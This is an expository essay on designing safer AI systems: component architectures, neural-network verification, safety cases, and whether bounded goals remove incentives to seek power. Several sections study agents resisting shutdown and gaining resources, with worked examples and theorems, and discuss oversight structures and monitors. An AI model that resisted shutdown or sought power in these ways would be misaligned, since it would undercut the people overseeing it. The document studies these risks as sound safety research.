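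A chemist might ask for ways to make a promising compound less toxic within six weeks and a fixed budget. Several generative models each write a number of plans. Other models compare the plans and look for faults, and most of the plans are rejected. These models then help a person choose one of the remaining plans. Task-oriented agents carry it out one step at a time, while independent monitors check the results and the chemist revises the plan.

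Drexler distinguished tactical from strategic decisions in 2019 to address the concern that people would be too slow to keep their role in the middle. People will hand over tactical decisions where speed matters, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. Strategic decisions, such as choosing a research programme, allow more time. A system that could make an excellent decision could instead offer a person several excellent options, and the person could still choose quickly if necessary.

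In this arrangement, the planning models get their goals from each new prompt, so they have no lasting goal to protect from change. Their plans also have to exist outside the model, in a form that other components can act on. Drexler says, with caveats, that people may be able to read these plans, and that a badly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. But people may not understand every plan that other components can carry out. For example, a robot can follow a list of reactions whose purpose no chemist can work out.

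Drexler says that one large, arbitrarily capable model could in principle fill all the roles. In later writing he calls this general approach "role architecture". The same model might be a proposer in one job and a critic in the next, with only a different prompt. Each job starts from the same frozen model and leaves it no memory, unless the task needs permanent storage, which people then have to inspect.

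This is a weaker form of separation than the one in the 2019 report, where a component might be unable to do something because it had never had the information. In a role architecture, a component may have both the information and the ability, but be limited by its instructions, its access and the other roles. Drexler thinks this can make imperfect models good enough, because each step is small and gets checked. That seems right if errors in the checks are independent of errors in the proposals, but copies of one foundation model may well miss the same faults.

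### A narrow agent, or broad knowledge without goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, offer another way to decide what to restrict. They divide agency into three "pillars": intelligence (including knowledge and reasoning), affordances (the actions available to a system), and goal-directedness (the tendency to prefer some outcomes to others). They argue that an AI system needs all three to cause loss of human control, so removing any one would prevent most of the danger.

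A narrow agent keeps its goal but has limited knowledge and can take few actions. Developers can train it on a restricted dataset for a specific task, or distil it from a general model by training a smaller model to reproduce part of what the larger one does. They can then confine its actions to one domain, such as driving a car or operating a robotic apparatus for drug discovery. Bengio and colleagues think such agents might be safe to operate if their abilities are limited enough, but warn that several narrow agents could collude.

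Their main proposal, which they call Scientist AI, removes a different pillar. It has very broad knowledge but no goals, and its only action is to estimate probabilities. One part, the world model, generates theories that could explain the available data. The other, the inference machine, uses these theories to estimate how likely an answer Y is, given a question X. In an ideal version, the calculation has two stages:

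P(theory given data) is proportional to P(data given theory) × 2^(−length of the theory in bits)

P(Y given X) = the sum, over all theories, of P(Y given X and the theory) × P(theory given data)

The first line gives more weight to theories that fit the data and are short. The second averages their predictions. Suppose two theories about a reaction explain the laboratory's records equally well, but one takes two more bits to write down. The longer theory gets a quarter of the shorter one's weight, so the shorter theory has a weight of 0.8 and the longer one 0.2. The shorter theory gives a 0.1% chance that the reaction will explode, and the longer one gives 30%. The average is 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.3, or about 6%. A system that used only the shorter theory would report 0.1%, and the chemist might go ahead with the reaction.

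The average also has only one correct value for each question, so an ideal system could not choose an answer for its effect on the chemist. A real neural network would only approximate that value. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power, and they treat the remaining errors as an important part of the research. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, as with the share prices, the system can predict what would happen in a world where it had no influence. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar method, which rewards a system according to what would have happened if nobody had read its answer.

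The two designs could work together. A narrow agent could run the robots, while Scientist AI estimates the chance that each proposed action would hurt someone and blocks any action above a set threshold. But a system without goals can become part of one that has them. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could repeatedly ask what an agent would do to achieve some goal and have another program carry out the answers. They propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to screen dangerous questions, and they say law and international agreements would also be necessary. A chemist could do less with the component laboratory, because each part has limited knowledge and abilities.

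Narrow agents already drive cars, whereas Scientist AI was still a research plan in 2025. Researchers had only tested the inference methods it relies on with short theories in particular domains, using networks much smaller than the leading models. As a nearer-term version, Bengio and colleagues planned to turn an existing frontier model into a guardrail. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, that year to pursue the work.

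### Orchestrators and small models

Many developers now join components more loosely than any of these proposals would. A general language model, the orchestrator, works like the controller in the single-agent laboratory, but it can also hand subtasks to other models, called sub-agents. Shared protocols make the components easy to connect. Under the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, a tool publishes a description of itself and the form of input it accepts, and any compatible application can make the tool available to a model. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from 2025, lets agents from different developers exchange tasks.

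This superficially resembles CAIS, which always included services that coordinate other services. But the laboratory's fixed script sends each output to a known place, so an engineer can list every path. An orchestrator instead chooses the path while it runs, and the user can make its goal as broad as they like, so nobody can list every path in advance. It often combines planning, choosing and acting, which the open agency model keeps apart. The sub-agents may be copies of one foundation model with different prompts. A protocol lets the orchestrator call a synthesis planner, but it doesn't ensure that the planner's routes are safe or that the planner will keep to its task. An orchestrated laboratory could therefore have all five components and still resemble the single-agent laboratory in most of the ways that matter.

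*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) argues for replacing large models with small ones in much of an agent system's work, which would bring practice closer to the 2019 picture. It observes that agent systems use language models mostly for a few repetitive jobs, such as filling in a form or choosing a tool, and that a small model can often do these well enough. A small model here is one that runs on an ordinary consumer device, which in 2025 meant under about ten billion parameters. To convert a working system that uses a large model, developers log the calls to that model, remove sensitive data and group the calls by type. They then choose a small model for each group and train it on those examples. The large model remains available for open-ended reasoning and conversation.

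This is a position paper that argues mainly about cost and flexibility, so it doesn't show that the resulting systems are safer. A small language model is still trained on a great deal of text outside its task. But the proposed procedure produces components with specified tasks, which developers can test and replace separately, and it gives companies a financial reason to build them. Whether such systems perform as well as one large agent is a separate dispute.

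Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a retrospective on twenty-seven articles, restates his central claim from 2019 more briefly: "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity." *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, by a sympathetic long-time reader, calls this refusal to picture AI as a kind of person a cornerstone of his thinking. Drexler argues that people can steer even superintelligent capabilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas. However, an orchestrator with a broad goal and a long list of tools is also a structured workflow. The retrospective says less about components and more about what people would do with them. Drexler expects AI to greatly expand what societies can build. He thinks the prospect of abundance could weaken the incentives for conflict, while uncertainty pushes rivals to cooperate and structured transparency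 lets them verify what the others are doing. These hopes depend on governments and companies as much as on engineering.

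## What can be specified, tested and proved about a component?

Each limit in the component laboratory is a claim about what a program will do with inputs that nobody has tried. Engineers can test such a claim by running the program on many inputs and looking for failures, or they can try to prove it for every input in a stated range. For ordinary software, El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend type systems, the rules in a programming language about what kind of data each function accepts and returns. With a rich type system, engineers can encode a module's specification and prove that the code meets it before running it. Neural networks are much harder to verify this way because their behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers set by training. Researchers have developed other methods for them and have used one aircraft system as a test case since 2017.

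### Forty-five networks that advise an aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses sensor measurements of a nearby aircraft to advise its own aircraft whether to turn. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then built a prototype that replaced the table with 45 small neural networks needing less than three megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried out a new verification program on this prototype.

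The system has seven inputs. Two of them, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, determine which network to use. That network receives the other five: the distance to the intruder (ρ), the direction of the intruder (θ), the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own (ψ), and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

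Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the inputs are continuous, so a network could still give bad advice somewhere between two simulated cases. Katz and colleagues therefore wrote down ten properties to prove. One of them requires that if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the network never advises "clear of conflict". In feet, radians and feet per second, this becomes:

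for every input with 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, own speed ≥ 980 and intruder speed ≥ 960:

score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the four turn scores

Reluplex tries to prove a property by searching for a counterexample, which here would be an input inside these ranges for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If it shows that none exists, the property holds. Most of the search is linear algebra, which computers do well. The networks' 300 internal units, called ReLUs, make the search difficult. Each one returns a weighted sum of earlier values if that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. A solver that tried both cases for every unit would have to check 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

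A network with two ReLUs shows how a solver can avoid most of this work. Suppose the output is y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between 0 and 1. Because x is never negative in this range, the second unit always returns 0 and the first always returns x. The output is therefore x, which is at most 1, so the solver proves the property without splitting into cases. If the range were −1 to 1, the solver might have to check positive and negative x separately.

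Reluplex uses this kind of reasoning on a much larger scale. It starts with values that may break some of the ReLU rules and repairs them one at a time. It splits a unit into its two cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the units, the bounds on the remaining values settled all the others. Seven of the ten properties were:

| Situation | Required behaviour | Result |
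|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500 | Held on 41 networks; no answer in time on 4 |
| Intruder far away and much slower | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Held on 1 network; failed on 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | Held on all 42 networks checked |
| Intruder directly ahead, moving away more slowly than the aircraft follows | Never "clear of conflict" | Held on all 42 networks checked |
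| Intruder near and approaching from the left | Strong right | Held on the 1 network checked |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | No answer in time on the 1 network checked |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | Failed on the 1 network checked |

The other three properties held on the single network checked for each. The failure in the last row confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures in the second row occurred because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the mistake was in the specification that ruled it out.

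Rounding errors could also make the proofs wrong. Reluplex used ordinary rounded arithmetic for speed, with checks to keep the errors small. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence but don't guarantee that the results are correct.

### From correct advice to avoiding a collision

The property about an approaching intruder provides less assurance than it seems to, because it applies only when the two aircraft are at most 1800 feet apart and closing at 1940 feet per second or more. At that point they have less than a second before they meet, and even a strong turn would move an aircraft only about 20 feet sideways. A network could satisfy the property and still allow a collision because it gave bad advice ten seconds earlier.

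To find out whether the advice prevents collisions, an analyst has to check the whole loop in which a network gives advice, the aircraft turns, the measurements change, and a network gives new advice. Katz and colleagues left this for later work. Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran did it for the same prototype in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, started from positions where the aircraft collide, and worked backwards to find earlier positions that could lead there. Although their assumptions favoured the system, including perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight, they found encounters in which the original networks, without the rounding, steered the aircraft into a collision.

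This result is consistent with the 2017 proofs, which covered single pieces of advice in chosen situations. It means that proving many sensible properties of a component may not establish the one people care about. The result applies to an early prototype, so it isn't evidence about any system in service.

### How large a network can engineers verify?

Verification tools have improved a great deal since Reluplex, and an annual competition allows a fair comparison between them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with eight teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. The next contest ranked thirteen tools on 24 sets, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). One set still consists of the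 ten ACAS Xu properties. Some checks of these properties took days or never finished in 2017, and each check now has a limit of 116 seconds.

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower bounds on each value in a network, layer by layer. If the bounds are too loose to settle a property, the tool divides the problem into smaller cases and calculates tighter bounds for each. In 2026 it settled 3164 of the 3373 problems in the main track, by proof or counterexample.

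An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while the largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, has 138 million. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to what a tool can prove, because the range of inputs matters too. The VGGNet-16 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values slightly, and the tool checks only whether the classifier's label could change. This kind of property, called local robustness, covers only inputs close to one image and doesn't establish that the original label was right.

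Newer designs are harder to verify. The competition includes two vision transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, but their developers cut them down to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. The two models label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Another set of problems uses image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. The best of these labels 85% of test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could certify only 60% as both correct and robust to tiny changes. On this network, 14% of the checks took more than 1000 seconds.

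The tools themselves can be wrong. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. Another entrant gave 955 such answers, partly because of a last-minute bug. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. This is a small example of the development services Drexler had in mind, and it also raises the question of how to check the tools that do the checking. The organisers hope eventually to require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can verify.

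In the component laboratory, then, engineers could probably prove useful properties of a small property predictor. They probably couldn't do the same for a synthesis planner built on a language model, because even a "small" language model may have ten billion parameters, about seventy times as many as VGGNet-16. Engineers can try to verify a small filter around the model instead. In one set of competition problems, a language model turns sentences into lists of numbers, and a network with 128 internal units decides whether a sentence is, for example, a user asking if they are talking to a robot. Verification tools try to prove that the network gives the right answer for every point in a box around known examples. The box contains the paraphrases that the researchers generated, but nobody can guarantee that it contains every way of asking the question. The proof also doesn't cover the language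 model that produced the numbers.

### Contracts, operating limits and a safety case

The temperature controller is simple enough to check together with the vessel it heats. Suppose the controller turns the heater on whenever the reading is below the setting and off otherwise. Engineers measure the vessel and find that the reading rises by at most 0.2 degrees per second with the heater on and falls by at most 0.1 with it off. Once the reading is within one degree of the setting, it must stay within that range, because a reading below the setting rises to no more than 0.2 degrees above it, and a reading at or above the setting falls to no more than 0.1 degrees below it.

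Engineers call such a band of safe states "forward invariant" because a system that enters it never leaves. Some problems in the 2026 competition test whether tools can prove this for neural networks that control simple machines. These machines have two to six changing quantities, such as position and speed, and a proof must cover every combination within set bounds. Whole-loop proofs are therefore possible for learned controllers too, at least when the controller and its surroundings are simple.

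The argument about the heater relies on facts about the vessel. Engineers write such facts into an assume-guarantee contract, which has the form "if the inputs and surroundings satisfy A, the output satisfies G". The controller's contract might be:

- **A:** the setting is between 20 and 150 °C; the thermometer is within 0.5 degrees of the liquid's true temperature; and the reaction gives off less heat than the vessel loses to the room.
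- **G:** after warming up, the liquid stays within 1.5 degrees of the setting; and the heater turns off within one second if the reading fails.

The figure of 1.5 is the sum of the largest gap between the liquid's temperature and the reading, 0.5, and the largest gap between the reading and the setting, 1. The condition about heat is necessary because the controller can only add heat. If a reaction heats itself faster than the vessel cools, no heater setting will stop the temperature from rising.

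Contracts let engineers check a system piece by piece. The thermometer's maker guarantees an accuracy of 0.5 degrees, which satisfies one of the controller's assumptions. The synthesis planner would have to guarantee that its routes stay within the heat limit, but nobody can prove this about a large learned planner. Instead, the laboratory's script can reject any route whose estimated heat release is above the limit. Engineers can easily prove that the script compares the two numbers correctly, but the estimate depends on chemistry and may be wrong. A system whose components all meet their contracts can still fail if the contracts leave something out.

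An operating domain is the set of conditions in which engineers have approved a system for use. Developers of self-driving cars use one to restrict a car to certain roads, speeds and weather. The controller's domain might be stirred, water-based mixtures of 50 to 500 millilitres at normal pressure. A larger volume would heat more slowly, and a thick liquid might be much hotter near the heater than at the thermometer. The controller can reject a setting of 200 °C, but it cannot measure volume or thickness, so something else has to enforce those limits, such as a scale under the vessel or a check by the chemist.

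All of this can go into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. At the top is a claim about harm, and below it are smaller claims with evidence for each:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The controller keeps the reading near the setting | The proof above; test runs at the edges of the operating domain | Measured heating rates that no longer hold, for example after someone replaces the heater |
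| The reading matches the liquid | Regular calibration; a second thermometer | Both thermometers slipping out of the liquid |
| A failed controller cannot overheat the vessel | A fixed power ceiling and a separate fuse | A reaction that produces its own heat |
| Nobody runs an unsuitable reaction | The script's heat check; the chemist's approval | A poor heat estimate; a hurried approval |

Only part of the first row is a proof, and the rest depends on measurements, hardware and people. A reader of the case can still see what each claim relies on and when to recheck it. For instance, if the laboratory buys a new heater, the engineers have to measure its heating rates before relying on the proof.

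### Where the agent's specification runs out

A team that tried to write the same documents for the single-agent laboratory would find some parts easy. The robots could reject any command outside their safe range, the bank could cap the agent's spending, and the supplier's website could block chemicals on a hazard list. These are contracts for the systems around the agent, and they are worth having because they hold whatever the agent does. The component laboratory would use many of the same ones.

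The agent itself is harder to specify. Its inputs include web pages, emails and experimental results, and its outputs include plans, purchases and messages. Five ranges of numbers describe an approaching intruder for ACAS Xu, but no set of ranges describes "an email that tries to trick the agent", so an assumption that excludes such emails can't be checked. The guarantee is even harder to specify than the assumption. "Never order the ingredients of a poison" is imprecise because many ordinary chemicals can be ingredients of one, and whether an order is dangerous depends on what else the agent has bought and what it will do next. "Never mislead the chemist" would require a definition of misleading that a program could apply to any message. The team would also have to specify a good way to look for a drug, which is partly what the agent is supposed to work out.

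El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two general reasons why some tasks are hard to specify formally. The first is that the specification would be too long. They define a formal specification as a program that can examine any other program and decide whether it meets the requirement. For many tasks, they think even the shortest such program would need more than a million lines of code. Translation is one of the tasks they consider extremely hard to specify. A checker could easily confirm that every number in a German chemistry patent also appears in the English version. But to confirm that the meaning is the same, it would have to contain about as much knowledge as the translator it was checking, so it would be roughly as complicated.

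Their other reason is disagreement. People who moderate a social media platform may agree that it should remove hate speech and still disagree about a particular post. A longer specification won't settle this, because the moderators want different things. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare this to criminal sentencing. Societies have never managed to write down the right punishment for every crime, so they specify who may make and change the rules, and how. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call this "specified governance". In one system they describe, donors, recipients, volunteers and a charity's staff all have a say in an algorithm that allocates donated food.

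Some narrow components have these limits too. For example, a component that does translation or moderation has no complete specification. With components, engineers can still put a hard-to-specify task in one place, restrict its access, and write exact contracts for the parts around it. In the single agent, the parts that are hard to specify also control purchases and the choice of experiments.

### Is "safe general-purpose AI" a contradiction?

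In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the first *International AI Safety Report*, Dobbe (2025) calls general-purpose AI safety an oxymoron. He draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that deals with the hazards of whole systems, including the people and procedures in them. In this discipline, safety goals make sense only for a system in use. Engineers first decide what must not happen in a particular hospital or aircraft, then work out what this requires of each part. A general-purpose model comes without a particular use, so engineers have nothing to derive its requirements from.

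Dobbe also warns against treating reliability as safety. A face-recognition system can work perfectly for someone who uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying can still be safe because pilots receive live measurements and train for sudden changes.

Dobbe's other main argument concerns what the safety engineer Nancy Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what a bridge designer can attempt, but software has no such physical limit, so developers keep adding to it until they no longer understand it. Leveson says the worst problems are those in which "nobody understands what the software should do or even what it should not do". Dobbe regards large generative models as the extreme case. He recommends simpler models, or no AI at all, for many safety-critical uses.

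The argument about context is correct, but it also applies to components. Holding a liquid at exactly 140 °C may be harmless or disastrous depending on the liquid, so the temperature controller isn't safe in isolation either. A hospital could also write a safety case for one use of a general model, with checks on its output, just as pilots manage with imperfect forecasts. So "oxymoron" is too strong a word to apply to every system that contains a general model. It is a much better objection to a developer's claim that the model itself is safe for whatever customers do with it. The single-agent laboratory falls somewhere between these cases, because it has one purpose but chooses its own methods.

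Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues offer a more hopeful answer in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their co-authors include Omohundro, Bengio and Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex. They think that even very general systems could come with quantitative guarantees, and propose three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
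2. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may only put a limit on the probability of harm.

In the laboratory, the specification might require the chance of a toxic release during any run to stay below one in a million. The agent could produce a plan by any method, but the robots would carry it out only if the verifier could prove that it met this limit. This avoids having to prove anything about the network's ten billion parameters, because the list of robot commands it writes is much smaller and clearer. The approach resembles Bengio's proposal to have a system without goals estimate the danger of each action, but it requires a proof instead of an estimate.

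Any proof then depends mostly on the world model. Bak and Tran's analysis of ACAS Xu had a very good one, since the motion of two aircraft is simple geometry, but they still had to assume that the intruder flew straight. If they had found no collisions, the result would have covered only intruders that flew straight. A world model for the laboratory's robots and common reactions seems feasible, though chemists know least about the reactions of new molecules. To predict whether a message would mislead the chemist, the model would have to include the chemist too. The specification also has to be right, and 35 of the ACAS Xu networks failed a property that their examiners then decided was unnecessary.

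Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that good world models and specifications are hard to build, and they expect AI systems to help write them while people check the results. In 2024 the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme directed by Dalrymple, to develop the approach. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that uses a model of a particular field to check what other AI systems propose to do there. An agent behind such a gatekeeper could have very wide knowledge but act only where someone has written a model good enough to support a proof. In the laboratory, the agent might be allowed to move liquids and heat vessels long before it was allowed to email suppliers.

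## Does a narrow, measurable goal remove the reasons to seek power?

Contracts and gatekeepers limit what a system can do, but they don't change what it would gain by getting around them. The temperature controller would be easier to trust if it had no use for extra money, a second computer or a longer working life. In his 2019 report, Drexler argues that AI services normally have no use for such things.

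### The argument from bounded tasks

Drexler takes instrumental convergence to apply to a wide but limited range of goals, those of indefinite scope and duration. His counterexample is Google's translation system, which has no goal beyond translating a given sentence. A more intelligent version might translate the sentence better, but it would still have only that sentence to translate, so any effort to protect its power supply for next year would be wasted.

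Drexler also argues that if an objective is bounded in space, time and scope, distant and later effects add nothing to the score, so optimisation neither favours nor discourages them. To discourage them, developers have to penalise the system for the resources it uses and for side effects that matter to people. Stronger optimisation then reduces the unwanted effects. Since off-task computation also counts against a component, he writes that optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

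This matters because, according to Drexler, useful work nearly always comes in bounded tasks. Asking users what they need, choosing a system, supplying it with resources, monitoring its quality and upgrading it must all be finished at an acceptable cost and without much delay.

### Chess and a backup power supply

Drexler himself reports a remark that counts against this argument. In a conversation around 1990, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky observed that a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. More computing power might always improve the next move, even though the goal concerns only 64 squares.

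Omohundro's example of a chess robot follows the same reasoning. He expected the robot to resist being turned off and to break into other machines, because it can't win games while switched off and would win more with more computers.

Neither goal is bounded in Drexler's sense. "The best possible game" has no stopping point, and the robot has all its future games to protect. A program that earns one point for winning one game, with ten minutes on its clock, loses nothing if someone switches it off afterwards. But during those ten minutes it could gain from using a thousand other computers if it could reach them. So a narrow subject does not remove the reasons to seek power, and a short horizon may not either.

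The temperature controller shows how much depends on the horizon. Suppose it earns 1 point for each minute in which the thermometer shows the right temperature. In every minute there is a 0.001 chance of a power cut, which ends all further reward. The controller earns its point for minute *t* only if the power has lasted that long, so a run of *T* minutes is worth, on average:

0.999 + 0.999² + … + 0.999^T = 999 × (1 − 0.999^T)

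Now suppose the controller can also connect a backup supply. This takes 5 minutes, during which the controller earns nothing and runs no risk. Once connected, the backup removes the danger, so the run is worth *T* − 5.

| Length of run (minutes) | Ignore the risk | Connect the backup | Gain from the backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 58.2 | 55 | −3.2 |
| 102 | 96.9 | 97 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 181.2 | 195 | 13.8 |
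| 1,000 | 631.7 | 995 | 363.3 |
| 10,000 | 999.0 | 9,995 | 8,996.0 |

In a one-hour run, the controller scores higher by ignoring the risk. The two choices score equally in a run of just under 102 minutes, and in a run of a week (about 10,000 minutes) the backup multiplies the score by ten. The controller measures the same quantity with the same thermometer in every row, so the value of self-preservation changes only because the horizon does.

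A more reliable power supply lengthens the break-even horizon but doesn't remove it. For small risks, the horizon is roughly √(2c/p) minutes, where c is the number of minutes protection takes and p is the risk per minute. If the chance of a power cut were a hundred times smaller, the backup would become worthwhile after about 1,000 minutes instead of 100. The length at which a task stops being bounded therefore depends on what threatens the task and how much time the system would need to remove the threat.

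### Actions, knowledge, costs and resets

A long horizon gives the controller a reason to connect the backup only if it can do so. If its only output is heater power, it can do no better in a 10,000-minute run than keep heating until the power fails. The limits on access described earlier therefore matter even for a component with a harmless goal. They also matter for short runs, as with the chess program and its borrowed computers.

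The controller also needs information, in some form, that power cuts happen and that the backup prevents them. A controller that an engineer writes from the vessel's equations has no such information. One that learns by trial and error might acquire it without understanding electricity, because it could find that runs in which it flips a certain switch tend to last longer. Broad knowledge is not harmful by itself, though. In a one-hour run, even a controller with complete knowledge of power stations would score best by ignoring the backup.

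The same calculation can include Drexler's penalty for side effects. If the controller loses 14 points for touching any equipment other than its heater, it will leave the backup alone in a run of 200 minutes. In a run of 10,000 minutes, the penalty would have to be almost 9,000 points to prevent it from using the backup. A fixed penalty that works in short tests can therefore fail in a long run. The designers also have to decide what counts as a side effect, and a penalty for connecting the backup won't discourage a more capable system from diverting the building's generator. Drexler suggests using books, news, court records and deliberately difficult examples to train models to predict which effects people would disapprove of. Such a model could catch a plan that people would recognise as bad, but he concedes that it may miss consequences that nobody can foresee.

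Even with a short horizon, the objective needs to penalize side effects, because a system that ignores everything after minute 60 also ignores damage that appears later. For example, without such a penalty, nothing would discourage it from wearing out a reactor, as long as the reactor lasted the hour.

Resetting the controller can keep its horizon short even when the work is long. The laboratory could split 10,000 minutes into about 167 one-hour runs, with the controller starting each run with a new score and no memory of the previous one. The controller then ignores the backup in every run and loses about 3% of its minutes to power cuts. A backup would still reduce this loss, but the laboratory's staff now decide whether it is worth installing.

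Resetting memory does not help if the developers choose controllers by their results over a longer period. Suppose they test many controllers and keep the one with the best monthly total. A controller that connects the backup in its first run will probably win, even though each run lasts only an hour. The selection process has then given it a month-long horizon. Something similar could happen if another program links many bounded tasks into one long plan.

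### What the theorems prove

The backup calculation is one example and could be unrepresentative. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked which actions are best for most goals. They used Markov decision processes, which are models with states, actions, and a probability of reaching each state after each action. A reward function gives every state a number. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 gives a reward *t* steps away a weight of γ^t.

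Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, after which it stays off forever, or keep running. If it keeps running, it enters a control room and from there can settle permanently in state A, B or C. We draw the reward for each state at random between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of γ = 0, only the next state counts. "Off" and "control room" are equally likely to have the higher reward, so the agent should accept shutdown for half of all reward functions. With γ close to 1, the final state matters most. "Off" is the best of the four final states only a quarter of the time, so the agent should keep running for three quarters of reward functions.

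Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which they calculate as an average over reward functions:

power of state *s* = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [the most discounted reward the agent can get starting from *s* − the reward in *s* itself]

Subtracting the reward in *s* leaves only what the agent can still influence, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the example, "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward, and the control room has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three.

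Their theorems don't depend on rewards being random. If "off" is best under some reward function, swapping the rewards of "off" and A produces a function under which the agent does better to keep running. Each reward function that favours shutdown can therefore be matched with one that favours running, and the extra options B and C supply more functions that favour running. In this sense, "most" reward functions favour the side with more options. The argument also covers goals as narrow as "be in state B", which gives 1 point there and 0 everywhere else. There are four such goals, one for each final state, and three of them give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, losing leads to a single "game over" screen, while surviving leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to stay alive in the long run, even though few of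 them resemble the game's real scoring.

The result about avoiding shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future. A discount rate reduces the weight of later rewards gradually, whereas a fixed horizon cuts them off, but the effect on the temperature controller is similar. Suppose its run never ends, but the point for minute *t* counts as only 0.99^t. The backup is still worth having, because the controller scores 94.1 points with it and 90.0 without it. If the point counts as 0.98^t, the backup lowers the score from 46.7 to 44.3.

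The theorems also assume optimal behaviour in finite models where the agent can see the whole state, but real trained systems are rarely optimal and seldom see everything. The claim about "most" reward functions counts every rearrangement of rewards equally, while designers choose their reward functions deliberately. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, though they suspect it may be hard to choose one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. An action that leads to more power also isn't always more likely to be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example where one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. This can happen because power measures how well an agent can do on average, not how often an action is best.

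Turner and colleagues give good reason to be suspicious of any far-sighted system that can avoid shutdown. They don't show that a particular controller with a one-hour objective will seek power, and their case of γ = 0 supports Drexler's view that short-sighted goals are different.

Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter tried to prove that a highly intelligent agent can be safe because its rewards stop early. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes their "boxed myopic" agent, BoMAI. A person works with the agent in a closed room, and once the door opens, the agent receives no more reward for that episode. It may understand the outside world very well and be able to make plans about it, but those plans can't increase its reward, because their effects would come back only after the rewards had ended. By contrast, AIXI, a theoretical agent that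 maximises reward over the long term, would eventually seek arbitrary power to control its own rewards.

Under its assumptions, the paper proves that BoMAI in the limit reaches human-level intelligence and is unambitious, meaning that it doesn't seek such power. The words "in the limit" matter because the safety depends on the agent believing that an open door means no more reward, which it has to learn first. Only informal arguments cover the earlier period, including the suggestion that human mentors could teach it this fact. The design is also impractical to run. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, reaches the same conclusion with both caveats. The design is a precise example of very wide knowledge combined with a short horizon, but engineers couldn't build the laboratory with it.

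### Training that looks one step ahead

A practical method has to shorten the horizon without making the system useless at long tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to do this by moving the foresight from the system to its overseer. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and its developers worked at Google DeepMind. It changes reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to more reward. The two methods favour different actions:

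ordinary training: the largest (reward now + expected later rewards)

MONA: the largest (reward now + approval)

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later. The overseer has to give it without seeing the action's results.

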